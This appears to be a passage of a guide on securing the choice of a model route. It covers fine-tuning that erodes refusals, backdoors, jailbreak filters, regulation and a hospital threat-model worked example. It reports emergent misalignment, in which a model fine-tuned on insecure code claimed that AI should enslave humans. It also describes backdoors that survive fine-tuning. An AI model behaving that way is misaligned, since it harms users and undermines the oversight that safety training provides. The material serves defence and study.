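| **Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA adapter** | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| **Qwen2.5-7B, all weights** | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
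| **Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA adapter** | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Training took only 25 updates (five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20), and all the weights were trainable. Fine-tuning on 100 examples from Dolly, another harmless dataset, had a similar effect, raising the rates to 66.9% for Llama and 73.6% for Qwen.

Some of this damage probably comes from rough training. Llama's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples. After 5,000 it fell to 28.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, and no team would release that model. Qwen is more worrying because a team that checked only the quality of the model's work could easily have missed the change. After 100 examples, Qwen had lost less than five points on MMLU but gave unsafe answers almost nine times as often.

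Extra safety training beforehand did not prevent the loss. The rate for the Llama model with 256 additional safety examples rose from 0% to 85.7%, higher than the ordinary version's rate. With 10,000 additional examples, it still reached 59.6%. A perfect score on the parent model is therefore a poor predictor of the fine-tuned model's score.

These models date from 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion weights. Guo and colleagues leave open whether the largest models are as fragile. Li and colleagues also found that purely harmless examples can compromise safety training. Their survey adds that fine-tuning can instead make a model refuse reasonable requests. The HEx-PHI results concern direct requests, so they don't show whether a model that has lost its refusals has also become easier to hijack.

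### Why refusals are easy to lose

A language model writes one token at a time, and its first few tokens largely settle whether it will refuse. Suppose the model is choosing between a token that starts a refusal and one that starts an answer, and m is the refusal token's score minus the other's. The probability of refusing is

1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Let m be the model's score for refusing a harmful request minus its score for answering, in logits. If m is 3, the model refuses 95% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers m to −1, it refuses 27% of the time. Fine-tuning can lower m because almost every example in an ordinary task dataset begins by answering. Training on these examples raises the score for answering, and the effect can spill over to harmful requests.

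Guo and colleagues looked inside a fine-tuned Llama model. The refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended higher. They argue that the model still recognises a harmful request, but that fine-tuning disrupts the last stage, where recognition turns into a refusal.

Part of their evidence is a measurement of how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. Let g be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, and F the average of ggᵀ over many harmful requests. A small change Δ to the weights changes the model's output probabilities by an amount roughly proportional to ΔᵀFΔ. If the top eigenvalue of F is large, a tiny change in at least one direction has a large effect. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, this eigenvalue rose 11.2-fold for refusals in one part of the final layer, but only about 1.2-fold for science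 questions.

This may be a symptom of the problem rather than its cause. The gradient for a token grows as the model gives it less probability, so a model that has stopped refusing will show larger gradients for refusals regardless of why it stopped. Another test has a similar weakness. Copying the final layer's values from the original model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the original score difference m, but this is unsurprising because those values determine the next token almost completely.

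The quick recovery is better evidence. Ten safety examples brought the rate of unsafe answers back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 harmless ones. Ten examples can hardly teach a model to recognise hundreds of different harmful requests, so most of its ability to recognise them must have survived.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations. Safety training may affect only a small part of the weights, or further training may pull the model back towards its much larger body of pre-training data. The resemblance between the task data and the original safety data may also matter. These explanations could all be true, but none gives a team a reliable way to pick safe examples. When Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, the rate for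 the ordinary Llama model was 52.7%, lower than the 76.2% for a random 100 but still far too high.

Fine-tuning a model on harmless requests that it had wrongly refused may also make it more willing to answer harmful ones. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies when this happens. A hospital might fine-tune on wrongly refused requests because its model won't discuss fatal overdoses with pharmacists.

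### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on flawed data can change a model's behavior beyond what it refuses. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a chosen set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were hostile or dangerous, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

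The researchers trained comparison models to find the cause. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned in this way. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure code with user requests explaining that it was for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code must have mattered. A third model, trained to comply with harmful requests, gave far fewer hostile answers to the open questions than the insecure-code model, which still refused many harmful requests. A test of refusals alone could therefore miss emergent misalignment.

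Later that year, OpenAI researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to a "toxic persona", and could strengthen or weaken the misaligned behaviour by adjusting them. Their explanation is that "I am the kind of assistant that harms users" is easier for the model to learn than a rule about code alone. Training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the change. Giordani, also in 2025, proposed instead that narrow training erodes the earlier safety training, much as harmless fine-tuning does. The computer-security comparison seems to count against this view, since identical code ought to cause similar erosion. But the requests were different, and that may have changed which weights the training altered.

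The practical risk is probably modest for most teams. Every example in the main experiment was flawed, whereas only some of a company's old code will be, and the effect was weaker in most of the other models tested. A software company that fine-tunes on its own code should still scan it for vulnerabilities first, which is worth doing anyway, and test the finished model with some questions unrelated to code.

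### Remedies and how well they work

Adding safety examples is the easiest remedy, and the recovery experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that a team may need only a few. After this repair, the Llama models' scores on three general tests mostly stayed the same or rose slightly, although one fell by 10.6 points on a reading test. A team can also mix safety examples into its task data from the start. Bianchi and colleagues reported in 2023 that adding about 3% made LLaMA models substantially safer, but adding too many made them refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A sensible mixture therefore also includes such harmless requests, paired with proper answers.

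Limiting how far the weights move also helps, at least with small datasets. In the table above, adapters prevented the loss completely after 100 examples, and they kept Llama's MMLU score within half a point of the original. After 5,000 examples, they protected Qwen fairly well but Llama much less. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on school maths problems substantially weakened safety in Llama-3.1-8B and a small Gemma model. Its proposed method, which preserves the internal structure behind refusals, kept much more of the models' safety.

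Guo and colleagues also tried ASAM, a training method designed to find weights where small changes have less effect. It protected the models much less than an adapter did. After 100 examples, the rate was 63.3% for Llama and 32.7% for Qwen. Adapters are the better default and also leak less private data, but models tuned with them still need testing.

To check whether the other measures worked, the team should give the parent and the fine-tuned model the same harmful requests, both in plain form and with known jailbreaks, along with some harmless requests that sound dangerous. The test needs enough requests to distinguish a real change from chance. If the rate of unsafe answers doubles from 6% to 12%, a test with 50 requests will show about three more failures, which could easily be chance, while a test with 300 will show about 18 more. An agent also needs hijacking tests that use its real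 tools in a sandbox. Because a few dozen updates can undo safety training, the team should repeat these tests after every fine-tune, however small.

Fine-tuning a model doesn't change filters that run outside it. One classifier can check the model's inputs and another its outputs. Anthropic reported in 2025 that such classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but required more computation and refused a few more harmless requests. A small team using a general-purpose filter would probably see a smaller reduction. Filters are also weaker against prompt injection, because an instruction to forward an invoice to a new address may look ordinary. Restricted permissions and human approval limit the damage even when the model is fooled, as they do with a backdoor.

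Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks at another. A team with an open-weight model therefore has good reason to combine defences, for example by including some safety examples in the data used to train an adapter, testing the resulting model and adding a filter.

### When the supplier hosts the fine-tuning

Customers who fine-tune through an API still choose the training data, so they can include safety examples. They can also retest the finished model and filter inputs and outputs in their own application. But they have little control over how far the weights move. The supplier may let customers set the learning rate and the number of passes, but only the supplier can apply a method like RefusalGuard, which changes the training procedure itself.

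In return, the supplier can screen the uploaded data and keep its usual filters around the finished model. Screening can miss harmful data. *Safety Offset Learning* cites research on disguising such data so that each training example looks innocent. Screening may also reject an honest customer's safety examples because they contain harmful requests. Before uploading anything, the customer should ask whether this will happen and whether the supplier's filters apply to fine-tuned models.

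### When this risk hardly matters

Suppose a team fine-tunes a language model to sort support emails into five folders, and its program accepts only the five folder names as output. A customer who jailbreaks the model can only make it choose the wrong folder. Even if the model has lost all its refusals, the program would reject a harmful answer, and the model has no tools to misuse. If the team has replaced the output layer with one that scores the five folders, the model cannot write text at all. Losing refusals is not a concern for a classifier trained from scratch for the same job, because it never had any.

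The risk still depends on what the program does with the label. If one folder is called "approved refunds" and the company pays whatever lands there, a sentence planted in an email could cost it money. The team should then test whether an attack can produce wrong labels, as it would with adversarial examples, and have someone check large payments. It doesn't need to test whether the model refuses to explain how to make a weapon.

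## What official guidance and law ask for at the point of choice

How much each of these risks matters depends on what the model is for, and the public bodies that advise on AI security start from the same position. Most of their published guidance on choosing a model is voluntary. Europe's standard on AI security is also voluntary, though it has numbered requirements. The EU's AI Act is binding, including on foreign companies that sell in the EU. A team's choice of route affects its legal duties under the Act, but the Act does not tell it which route to take.

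### Advice from security agencies

The 2023 guidelines by NCSC and CISA, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed, are the most direct official statement on this choice. The guidelines say developers should make sure that training a new model, using an existing one (with or without fine-tuning) or calling an external API is "appropriate" to their requirements. Developers' threat model should inform the choice, and they should review it regularly as attacks and research change.

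Some recommended checks depend on how a team gets its model. A team that works with an outside model provider should evaluate the provider's security. If the team imports weights, it should scan them and open them in isolation, as it would any untrusted code. If it uses an external API, it should control what data leaves the organisation, for example by making users log in and confirm before they send sensitive information. A team that trains or retrains a model should check and clean the data.

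The guidelines also list things to consider when selecting a model, including its complexity, how easily the team can adapt it, whether anyone can explain its outputs, and where its components came from. They include no method for weighing these against each other, so a hospital would have to decide for itself which matters more if the model with the best-documented origins were also the hardest to explain.

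NCSC comes closer to stating a preference in its machine-learning principles. In Principle 2.4, it advises teams to start with classical, easily interpreted techniques where possible and to use a neural network only if the project needs one. A decision tree, for instance, is a series of simple tests that a person can read. If the tree behaves oddly, the team can find the test responsible and add a rule to correct it.

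NCSC's other reason is capacity, which depends on a model's design and number of weights. A model with too much capacity for its dataset may still perform well, but it is more likely to memorise training data and gives an attacker more room to hide malware. It may also behave unreliably on a wider range of inputs that the training data did not cover.

Teams usually train simple models on their own data, so this advice favours training from scratch for a job such as predicting which invoices will be paid late, but is little help to a team that needs a chatbot. For large models, NCSC acknowledges that pre-trained and hosted models save a lot of money, but warns that they may expose a team to transfer attacks designed for the base model. Its warning in Principle 1.3 about publicly naming the parent model concerns the same danger.

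The Australian Cyber Security Centre's supply-chain guidance, first published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, covers everything from fully outsourced systems to in-house development. For services bought from a supplier, it suggests contract terms that restrict the use of customer data for training, grant audit rights and require continuity of service. These terms address two problems described earlier, data retention and the sudden loss of a model, though a small customer may not have the bargaining power to get them.

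The Australian guidance also lists fine-tuning, pruning and compression among the effective ways to disrupt malicious changes to a model, though often with some loss of performance. This is plausible for malware hidden in the digits of the weights, which even small changes can scramble. The techniques are much less reliable against backdoors, which can survive fine-tuning or stay inactive until fine-tuning or compression activates them. The guidance says only that these techniques can reduce some attacks, so a team should not rely on them to make a suspicious parent model safe.

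### The European standard

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, is more specific about who should do what. ETSI, a European standards organisation, adopted it on 8 December 2025. It is based on a voluntary code of practice that the UK government published in January 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse the standard and withdraw any conflicting standards. National adoption does not make it law, but a customer can require a supplier to follow it by contract.

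The standard calls anyone who creates or adapts an AI model or system a Developer, and anyone who deploys or maintains one in their own infrastructure a System Operator. One organisation can be both. A team that fine-tunes a model therefore has a Developer's responsibilities, even if it trains only a small adapter. In the clauses below, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

| Clause | Who | What they have to do |
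|---|---|---|
| **5.1.2-1** | Developer and/or System Operator | When deciding whether to create a system, shall document the need for it, its AI security risks and ways to reduce them |
| **5.1.2-4 and 5.1.2-7** | Developer or System Operator | Shall assess the AI-specific risks of external components and carry out due diligence on external providers |
| **5.1.3-1** | Developer and System Operator | Shall analyse threats; threat modelling should cover attacks such as data poisoning and membership inference |
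| **5.2.3-2** | System Operator | Shall be able to justify in writing the use or adaptation of a model that is not well documented or secured |
| **5.2.3-2.1** | Developer and System Operator | Shall assess the risks of such a model and put controls in place |
| **5.2.3-3** | Developer and System Operator | Shall re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use |
| **5.2.4-1.2** | Developer | Shall release hashes for model components it makes available to others |
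| **5.2.4-2 and 5.2.4-2.1** | Developer | Shall document where public training data came from and how it obtained and used the data; should record at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time |

Clause 5.2.3-2 could apply to many models, because the standard does not define "well-documented". Read strictly, the term could require the training data itself, which few open-weight models come with, so a team would need a written justification for using almost any of them. A looser reading would accept a detailed description from the developer. ETSI gives the lack of another supplier as an example of a justification, which suggests that it does not intend to ban poorly documented models.

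The provenance requirement is most useful to a team that chooses its own training data. If someone reports that a website hosted poisoned pages in March, the team can check whether it copied them that month. A fine-tuning team can do the same for its task data, but for the parent model it has to rely on the records the original developer kept and will share.

Clause 5.1.3-1.2 also affects the choice of route, although it does not mention routes. It requires Developers to manage the risks of functions that a system does not need, such as image processing in a model used only for text. Large pre-trained models have many more such functions than a classifier trained for one job. Like NCSC's advice on capacity, this requirement favours the smallest model that can do the work.

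### NIST's unfinished overlays

NIST, the US standards institute, is preparing security guidance for AI in the form of overlays. An overlay adapts the controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, which US federal agencies use, to a particular technology. The outline by NIST (2026) proposes four separate volumes, covering the use and fine-tuning of predictive AI, the adaptation and use of generative AI, guidance for AI developers, and agents.

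NIST groups fine-tuning with using a model, while ETSI counts a team that fine-tunes as a Developer. NIST's grouping makes sense for a team that inherits nearly everything in its model, but ETSI's better reflects the evidence that a hundred training examples can remove most of a model's refusals.

Under control SA-11(02), the outline includes a useful assumption for comparing routes, that threat modelling uses consistent methods whether the organisation or another department trains the model or a vendor supplies it. A team that examined its own model closely but accepted a vendor's assurances would not be comparing the two fairly.

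NIST planned to publish the first drafts by the third quarter of fiscal year 2026 (April to June). In early December, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only a 2025 concept paper and the January outline. NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems in October 2026 to comply with an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. NIST aims to finish the series in 2027, if it has the resources.

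### When a team becomes a model provider under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, to document their models, give certain information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also address dangers such as large-scale cyberattacks.

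Article 53 exempts many open-source models from the first two duties, unless they pose systemic risk. A team that downloads an exempt model may therefore have no legal right to the documentation that the supplier of a hosted model would have to provide. The developer still has to publish the training summary.

A company that trains its own model takes on these duties only if the model is general-purpose and the company places it on the EU market. The European Commission's guidelines (2025) are not binding but show how it intends to apply the Act. Under them, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic calculations a computer performs) and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. That is about a third of the computing used to train GPT-3. Training a spam filter takes far less, and the filter cannot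 generate language, images or video.

A company that fine-tunes someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that this threshold applies only to downstream companies. If the original provider fine-tunes its own model, the result is legally still the same model.

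Ordinary fine-tuning is far below the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is

compute ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens processed. If a team trains all the parent's weights, N is the same for both rounds of training, so the ratio depends only on the number of tokens. Suppose the parent has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A hospital that fine-tunes it with ten passes over 5,000 notes of 1,000 tokens each processes 50 million tokens, or about one 300,000th of the original amount. Even continued pre-training on 100 billion tokens of medical text would use less than 1%. The hospital would need more than 5 trillion tokens to pass the threshold.

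If a company neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²³ FLOP, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to Freshfields. For the 8-billion-weight model, the lower threshold is equivalent to training on about 700 billion tokens. The company could therefore cross the threshold with about a seventh as much training as one that knows the parent model's compute.

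A company that becomes a provider in this way normally has to document only its modification, including the extra data and computing used. However, if the parent model poses systemic risk, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* says the company must meet all the systemic-risk obligations and notify the Commission. The original provider keeps its own duties, so both companies may have to comply.

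It is less clear whether a small modification can ever be enough to make the modifier a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, treats the threshold as a rule of thumb and the significant change itself as the real test. The difference could matter if someone used a trivial amount of computing to remove the safety training from a very capable model, because the change in risk might still be significant.

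The threshold is based on the amount of computing used, not on security. Ten poisoned examples can make a model write vulnerable code even if the team's fine-tuning stays far below the threshold. A team that fine-tunes a model may therefore have no duties as a model provider and still need to repeat all its security tests.

Teams that download a model should also check whether its developer permits use in the EU. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the original developer keeps the model duties unless it explicitly excludes the EU market. If it has, a company that builds the model into a product for that market can become the provider, even if it hasn't changed the weights.

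### How the law stands in late 2026

Providers of general-purpose models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so a customer could lose a hosted model because the provider breached its duties. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

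The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 of the companies the Commission contacted had not published detailed summaries of their training content. A team choosing a parent model can check for this summary in a few minutes. If it is missing, the team has a reason to ask the developer questions, though a published summary will not reveal a backdoor.

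Separate rules apply to high-risk AI systems, based on what the system does rather than how the team got the model. A company that sells software for screening job applicants must follow them whether it trained the model itself or calls an API. Article 15, the part of the Act closest to model security, requires high-risk systems to have suitable protection against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality.

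These rules are not yet in force. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A team that plans to replace its parent model later should take legal advice on whether the replacement would count as a significant change.

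### What the texts leave to the team

The same team can have a different role under each text. The table assumes that the team itself deploys the model. A team that builds an application around someone else's model may also be a Developer of that application under the ETSI standard.

| | Hosted model, unchanged | Open-weight model, unchanged | Fine-tuned open-weight model | Model trained from scratch |
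|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Role under the ETSI standard** | System Operator | System Operator | Developer and System Operator | Developer and System Operator |
| **Planned NIST guidance** | Volumes on use | Volumes on use | Volumes on use, which include fine-tuning | Volume for developers |
| **EU duties for a general-purpose model** | Supplier | Original developer, unless it has excluded the EU | Original developer; also the team if it makes a significant change | Team, if it places the model on the EU market |

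The agencies and standards bodies agree that a team should model the threats, investigate its suppliers and record where its components came from. Their advice differs on how widely to share those records. ETSI's clause 5.2.3-2.2 requires a System Operator that uses a poorly documented model to share its justification with end-users. That justification will probably name the model, and NCSC advises teams to think carefully about disclosing which model they use.

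None of these bodies says which route is safest. That is reasonable, since a route that protects a hospital's records may be a poor choice for a shop's product descriptions. They also give no method for comparing routes, which is a more serious gap. NCSC suggests trying several types of model on the team's own data, which helps with accuracy and robustness but not with exposures outside the model. A hospital can't learn from those trials whether sending its notes to a supplier is worse than running a weaker model that an attacker can download and study. ETSI lets System Operators consider cost and their own tolerance for risk when they choose controls, so two teams could follow the standard correctly and choose different routes for the same job.

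## Threat modelling the choice: a worked example

A team can compare the routes by drawing up a threat model for each one before it commits to any. The work has eight steps:

1. List what the team must protect, including people who could come to harm.
2. Name the plausible attackers, what each can already reach and what each wants.
3. Draw the path that data takes under each candidate route.
4. Mark every point where an outsider supplies something or could read something.
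5. Estimate how likely each threat is and how much harm it would do.
6. Add the controls the team can afford, and lower the estimates to match.
7. Compare what remains.
8. Write down what would reopen the decision.

A team that picks its model first will go through steps 3 to 6 only for that model, and won't learn what the alternatives would have exposed.

### Lists of known threats

Few teams could name the relevant threats from memory. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites Kumar and colleagues, who conducted interviews at 28 organisations and found that most machine-learning engineers and incident responders lacked the skills to secure their systems. Public lists help fill this gap, and each suits a different step.

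MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of what attackers do to machine-learning systems, with case studies. It is most useful for naming attackers and checking what they have achieved before. NCSC notes that ATLAS entries come from real attacks, demonstrations by security teams and academic research, so an entry does not show that a technique is common.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of software flaws, publishes a guide called the AI Exchange. Its opening part, *AI Security Overview*, lists a team's responsibilities under three arrangements. A team that uses a hosted model is responsible for its application, its prompts, the model's permissions and monitoring. If it runs an outside model itself, it also has to check the files, isolate the machine and install patches. If it trains or adapts a model, it is also responsible for the training data, the pipeline, the evaluation and the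 decision to release. This is a handy checklist for step 4, but a route with more duties is not necessarily more dangerous. An earlier version of the guide warns that a team that does no training can leave the model's maker to handle some threats and still suffer the results.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) covers the supply chain in more detail. Its risk list has separate tables for making a model and for using someone else's, and gives a mitigation and a likely impact for each threat. In June 2025, CoSAI criticised other frameworks, including ATLAS, for concentrating on deployed models and giving too little attention to where a model came from. OWASP's guide now has entries on managing the supply chain for data, models and hosting. CoSAI also warns against assuming that a model is secure because the team built it in-house, which is a reason not to score training from scratch as zero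 for every threat.

### Tests with practitioners

Researchers have tried a few threat-modelling methods for machine learning on real systems. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool called ThreatFinderAI. The user draws the system with labelled symbols, and the tool looks up threats to each part in ATLAS, the OWASP guide and a catalogue from the EU's cybersecurity agency.

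Four experts first modelled a healthcare data platform by hand and found 44 threats. Seven people without cybersecurity training then tried to recreate the model with the tool. The experts judged that four of the seven, including a pharmacist who knew little about AI, had found every relevant threat. However, the experts were judging the results against their own model, and the tool's catalogue of 96 threats already contained all 44, so the participants had to recognise threats rather than think of them.

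A later test by other researchers gave less favourable results. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied ThreatFinderAI and two other methods to a small company's system that uses a hosted language model to read customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications, a short list meant to raise awareness. Nine of the ten categories applied to the system. ThreatFinderAI and one of the other methods each covered four of the nine, and the remaining method covered three.

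None of the methods found the supply-chain category, a serious gap for a team choosing between routes because the routes differ most in their supply chains. A team that uses such a tool should also go through CoSAI's supply-chain tables by hand. Seven of the company's developers preferred ThreatFinderAI, but they had only read a report on the three methods and had not used them. Both studies are small, and neither tested whether threat modelling leads a team to choose a better model.

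### A hospital group and its referral letters

Suppose a hospital group receives 200,000 referral letters a year from family doctors. It wants a model to label each letter urgent or routine so that its specialists can read the urgent ones first, though they would still read every letter within a week. The group has kept last year's letters, each with the label a specialist gave it.

It is considering a hosted language model, an open-weight language model running unchanged on its own servers, the same model fine-tuned on last year's letters, and a small classifier trained from scratch on those letters.

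The group has to protect its patients' health and the confidentiality of their letters. It also has to protect the rest of its network, which an attacker could reach from the machine that runs the model, and keep the sorting service going. It considers four kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | What they can reach | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| **Criminal group** | Systems connected to the internet, stolen passwords, perhaps a supplier | Letters to sell or hold to ransom |
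| **Publisher of malicious models** | A model hub | Control of any machine that loads the model |
| **Referring practice** | The text of its own letters | Earlier appointments for its patients |
| **Dishonest employee or contractor** | Stored letters, labels and weights | Data to sell, or a change in how the model sorts |

The group leaves out hostile states because it assumes they have easier ways to disrupt a hospital. It should record this assumption in writing too.

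In every route, a letter arrives, a program turns the scan into text, the model labels it and the letter joins a queue. The hosted route adds a round trip to the supplier. The unchanged open-weight model adds one download from a hub. Fine-tuning and training from scratch both need a second path, from the archive of old letters through cleaning and training to a new set of weights. Von der Assen and colleagues recommend including the original data collection in the diagram, even if a supplier did it, so the diagrams should also show the web pages the two language models were trained on.

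A drawing can reveal a problem outside the model. If the program that reads the scans is a cloud service, every letter leaves the hospital whichever route the group picks, and running the model locally protects much less than it seems to. OWASP advises recording who is responsible for each component, which would reveal this problem.

For the outsiders, *Threat Modeling for AI* (2025) suggests separating what attackers could gain inside the team's own product from what they inherit through components the team brings in. An intruder would have to break into the hospital's storage to alter the fine-tuned weights, but anyone can study the parent model, and the hospital can't prevent that.

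The group then chooses its controls. Its software accepts only the two labels, so the model's answer cannot reveal what a letter says. For the hosted route, it removes names before sending a letter and signs an agreement that the supplier will store nothing. It downloads the open-weight model from the maker's verified account and first loads it on an isolated machine. If it trains a model, it keeps the weights private and encrypts the training letters. OWASP includes a step for verifying outside parties' responsibilities, so the group should rely on a supplier's controls only as far as it can check them.

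NCSC also advises planning for a sudden rise in the error rate. The team cannot rely on the model to report one, so specialists check a sample of the letters labelled routine the same day they arrive.

### Expected losses

The expected yearly loss for a route is

L = p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + pₙcₙ

where pᵢ is the probability that threat i happens in a year and cᵢ is what it would cost. A probability of 2% means about one such event in 50 years of service. The sum is valid even if the threats are connected, as long as the team does not count the cost of one break-in under two headings.

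All the probabilities and costs below are made up to show the arithmetic. They take the controls into account and include only the risk that the model adds. For example, the hospital would have to store letters anyway, and a practice can exaggerate a patient's symptoms without AI.

| Threat (assumed cost) | Hosted | Open-weight, unchanged | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bulk leak of letters (£4 million)** | 2% = £80,000 | 0.5% = £20,000 | 1% = £40,000 | 1% = £40,000 |
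| **Letters recovered from the weights (£1 million)** | 0 | 0 | 1% = £10,000 | 0.5% = £5,000 |
| **Malicious file or library (£2 million)** | 0.1% = £2,000 | 0.5% = £10,000 | 0.5% = £10,000 | 0.2% = £4,000 |
| **Backdoor that mis-sorts letters (£3 million)** | 0.1% = £3,000 | 0.1% = £3,000 | 0.1% = £3,000 | 0.02% = £600 |
| **Letters worded to jump the queue (£100,000)** | 5% = £5,000 | 10% = £10,000 | 5% = £5,000 | 3% = £3,000 |
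| **Model withdrawn or changed (£250,000)** | 10% = £25,000 | 1% = £2,500 | 1% = £2,500 | 0 |
| **Expected yearly loss** | **£115,000** | **£45,500** | **£70,500** | **£52,600** |

The unchanged open-weight model comes out best, mainly because the hospital neither sends its letters away nor makes extra copies for training. But its lead over the model trained from scratch is only £7,100. If the chance of a bulk leak from the training store were 0.8% instead of 1%, training from scratch would be ahead. Nobody can estimate the chance of a rare event that precisely, so the two are effectively tied.

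The hosted model is more firmly in last place. It would match the fine-tuned model only if its chance of a bulk leak fell from 2% to about 0.9%. A supplier that could prove it stored nothing might achieve that, so the group has a reason to press for evidence before rejecting the hosted model.

The differences between the routes in the table are also smaller than many engineers' annual salaries, so the cost of building and running each system could easily matter more. The group should include that cost in the comparison.

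### Changing the assumptions

The next step is to change the doubtful numbers one at a time and see whether the order changes. These totals are in thousands of pounds and follow from the assumptions above.

| | Hosted | Open-weight, unchanged | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original assumptions** | 115.0 | **45.5** | 70.5 | 52.6 |
| **Backdoors ten times as likely** | 142.0 | 72.5 | 97.5 | **58.0** |
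| **Data leaks cost half as much** | 75.0 | 35.5 | 45.5 | **30.1** |
| **Differential privacy for the trained models** | 115.0 | **45.5** | 61.5 | 48.1 |

If backdoors are ten times as likely as assumed, training from scratch becomes the best route because it is the least exposed to them. The ranking already changes when they are about four times as likely. No one has measured how often parent models contain backdoors, and a guess of 0.1% could easily be wrong by a factor of four.

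Halving the cost of a leak also favours training from scratch, though a cut of just under 30% is enough. The unchanged model's main advantage is that it needs no training copies of the letters, and this matters less when a leak would cost less.

Differential privacy does not change the order. The table is based on it preventing 90% of the cases in which an attacker recovers letters from the weights, but that risk was already small. It does not protect the folder of letters used in training. Keeping that folder offline between training runs would cost little, and if it cut the chance of a bulk leak from 1% to 0.6%, it would save £16,000 a year for either trained model. Differential privacy saves £9,000 for the fine-tuned model and £4,500 for the one trained from scratch, before counting any loss of accuracy.

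### The cost of a poor model

So far the comparison includes only deliberate attacks and supplier problems. A model that makes more mistakes also harms patients, even if nobody attacks it. NCSC adds that a badly chosen model may be easier to exploit as well as less accurate, so a team that accepts a weak model for the sake of security may not end up more secure.

Suppose 10,000 of the 200,000 letters are urgent. When the model labels one of them routine, a specialist reads it a few days late unless the daily check catches it. Most of these delays do no harm, but if one in 1,000 leads to an injury that the hospital prices at £200,000, the average cost of a missed letter is £200. These figures, like the error rates in the table, are assumptions.

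| | Hosted | Open-weight, unchanged | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Urgent letters missed (assumed)** | 4% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| **Yearly cost of missed letters** | £80,000 | £120,000 | £60,000 | £100,000 |
| **Expected loss from the first table** | £115,000 | £45,500 | £70,500 | £52,600 |
| **Total** | £195,000 | £165,500 | **£130,500** | £152,600 |

The fine-tuned model now ranks first, although it was third on security alone. It stays first if leaks cost half as much. If backdoors are ten times as likely, its figure is £157,500, close to the £158,000 for the model trained from scratch.

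Differential privacy looks less attractive when the cost of missed letters is included. For the fine-tuned model, it saves £9,000, which is the cost of 45 missed letters. At these prices, the hospital is better off without it if it raises the share of urgent letters missed from 3% to more than 3.45%, though the patients whose letters are in the training data might reasonably disagree.

Unlike the chance of a backdoor, the error rates are easy to measure before the group decides. It can set aside 2,000 of last year's urgent letters and run each candidate on them. If a model's true error rate is 3%, the measured rate should usually be within about 0.75 percentage points of that, which is close enough to tell 3% from 5%. Testing the hosted model means sending it some letters, so the hospital should remove the names and sign the agreement first.

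### What would reopen the decision

The regular reviews that NCSC and CISA recommend are easy to put off, so the hospital should also write down specific events, with numbers where the comparison supplies them. If it chooses the fine-tuned model, its list might read:

- The daily checks suggest that the model now misses more than about 4.1% of urgent letters. At that point, training from scratch would be cheaper on the original assumptions.
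- Someone finds a backdoor in the parent model or a close relative of it.
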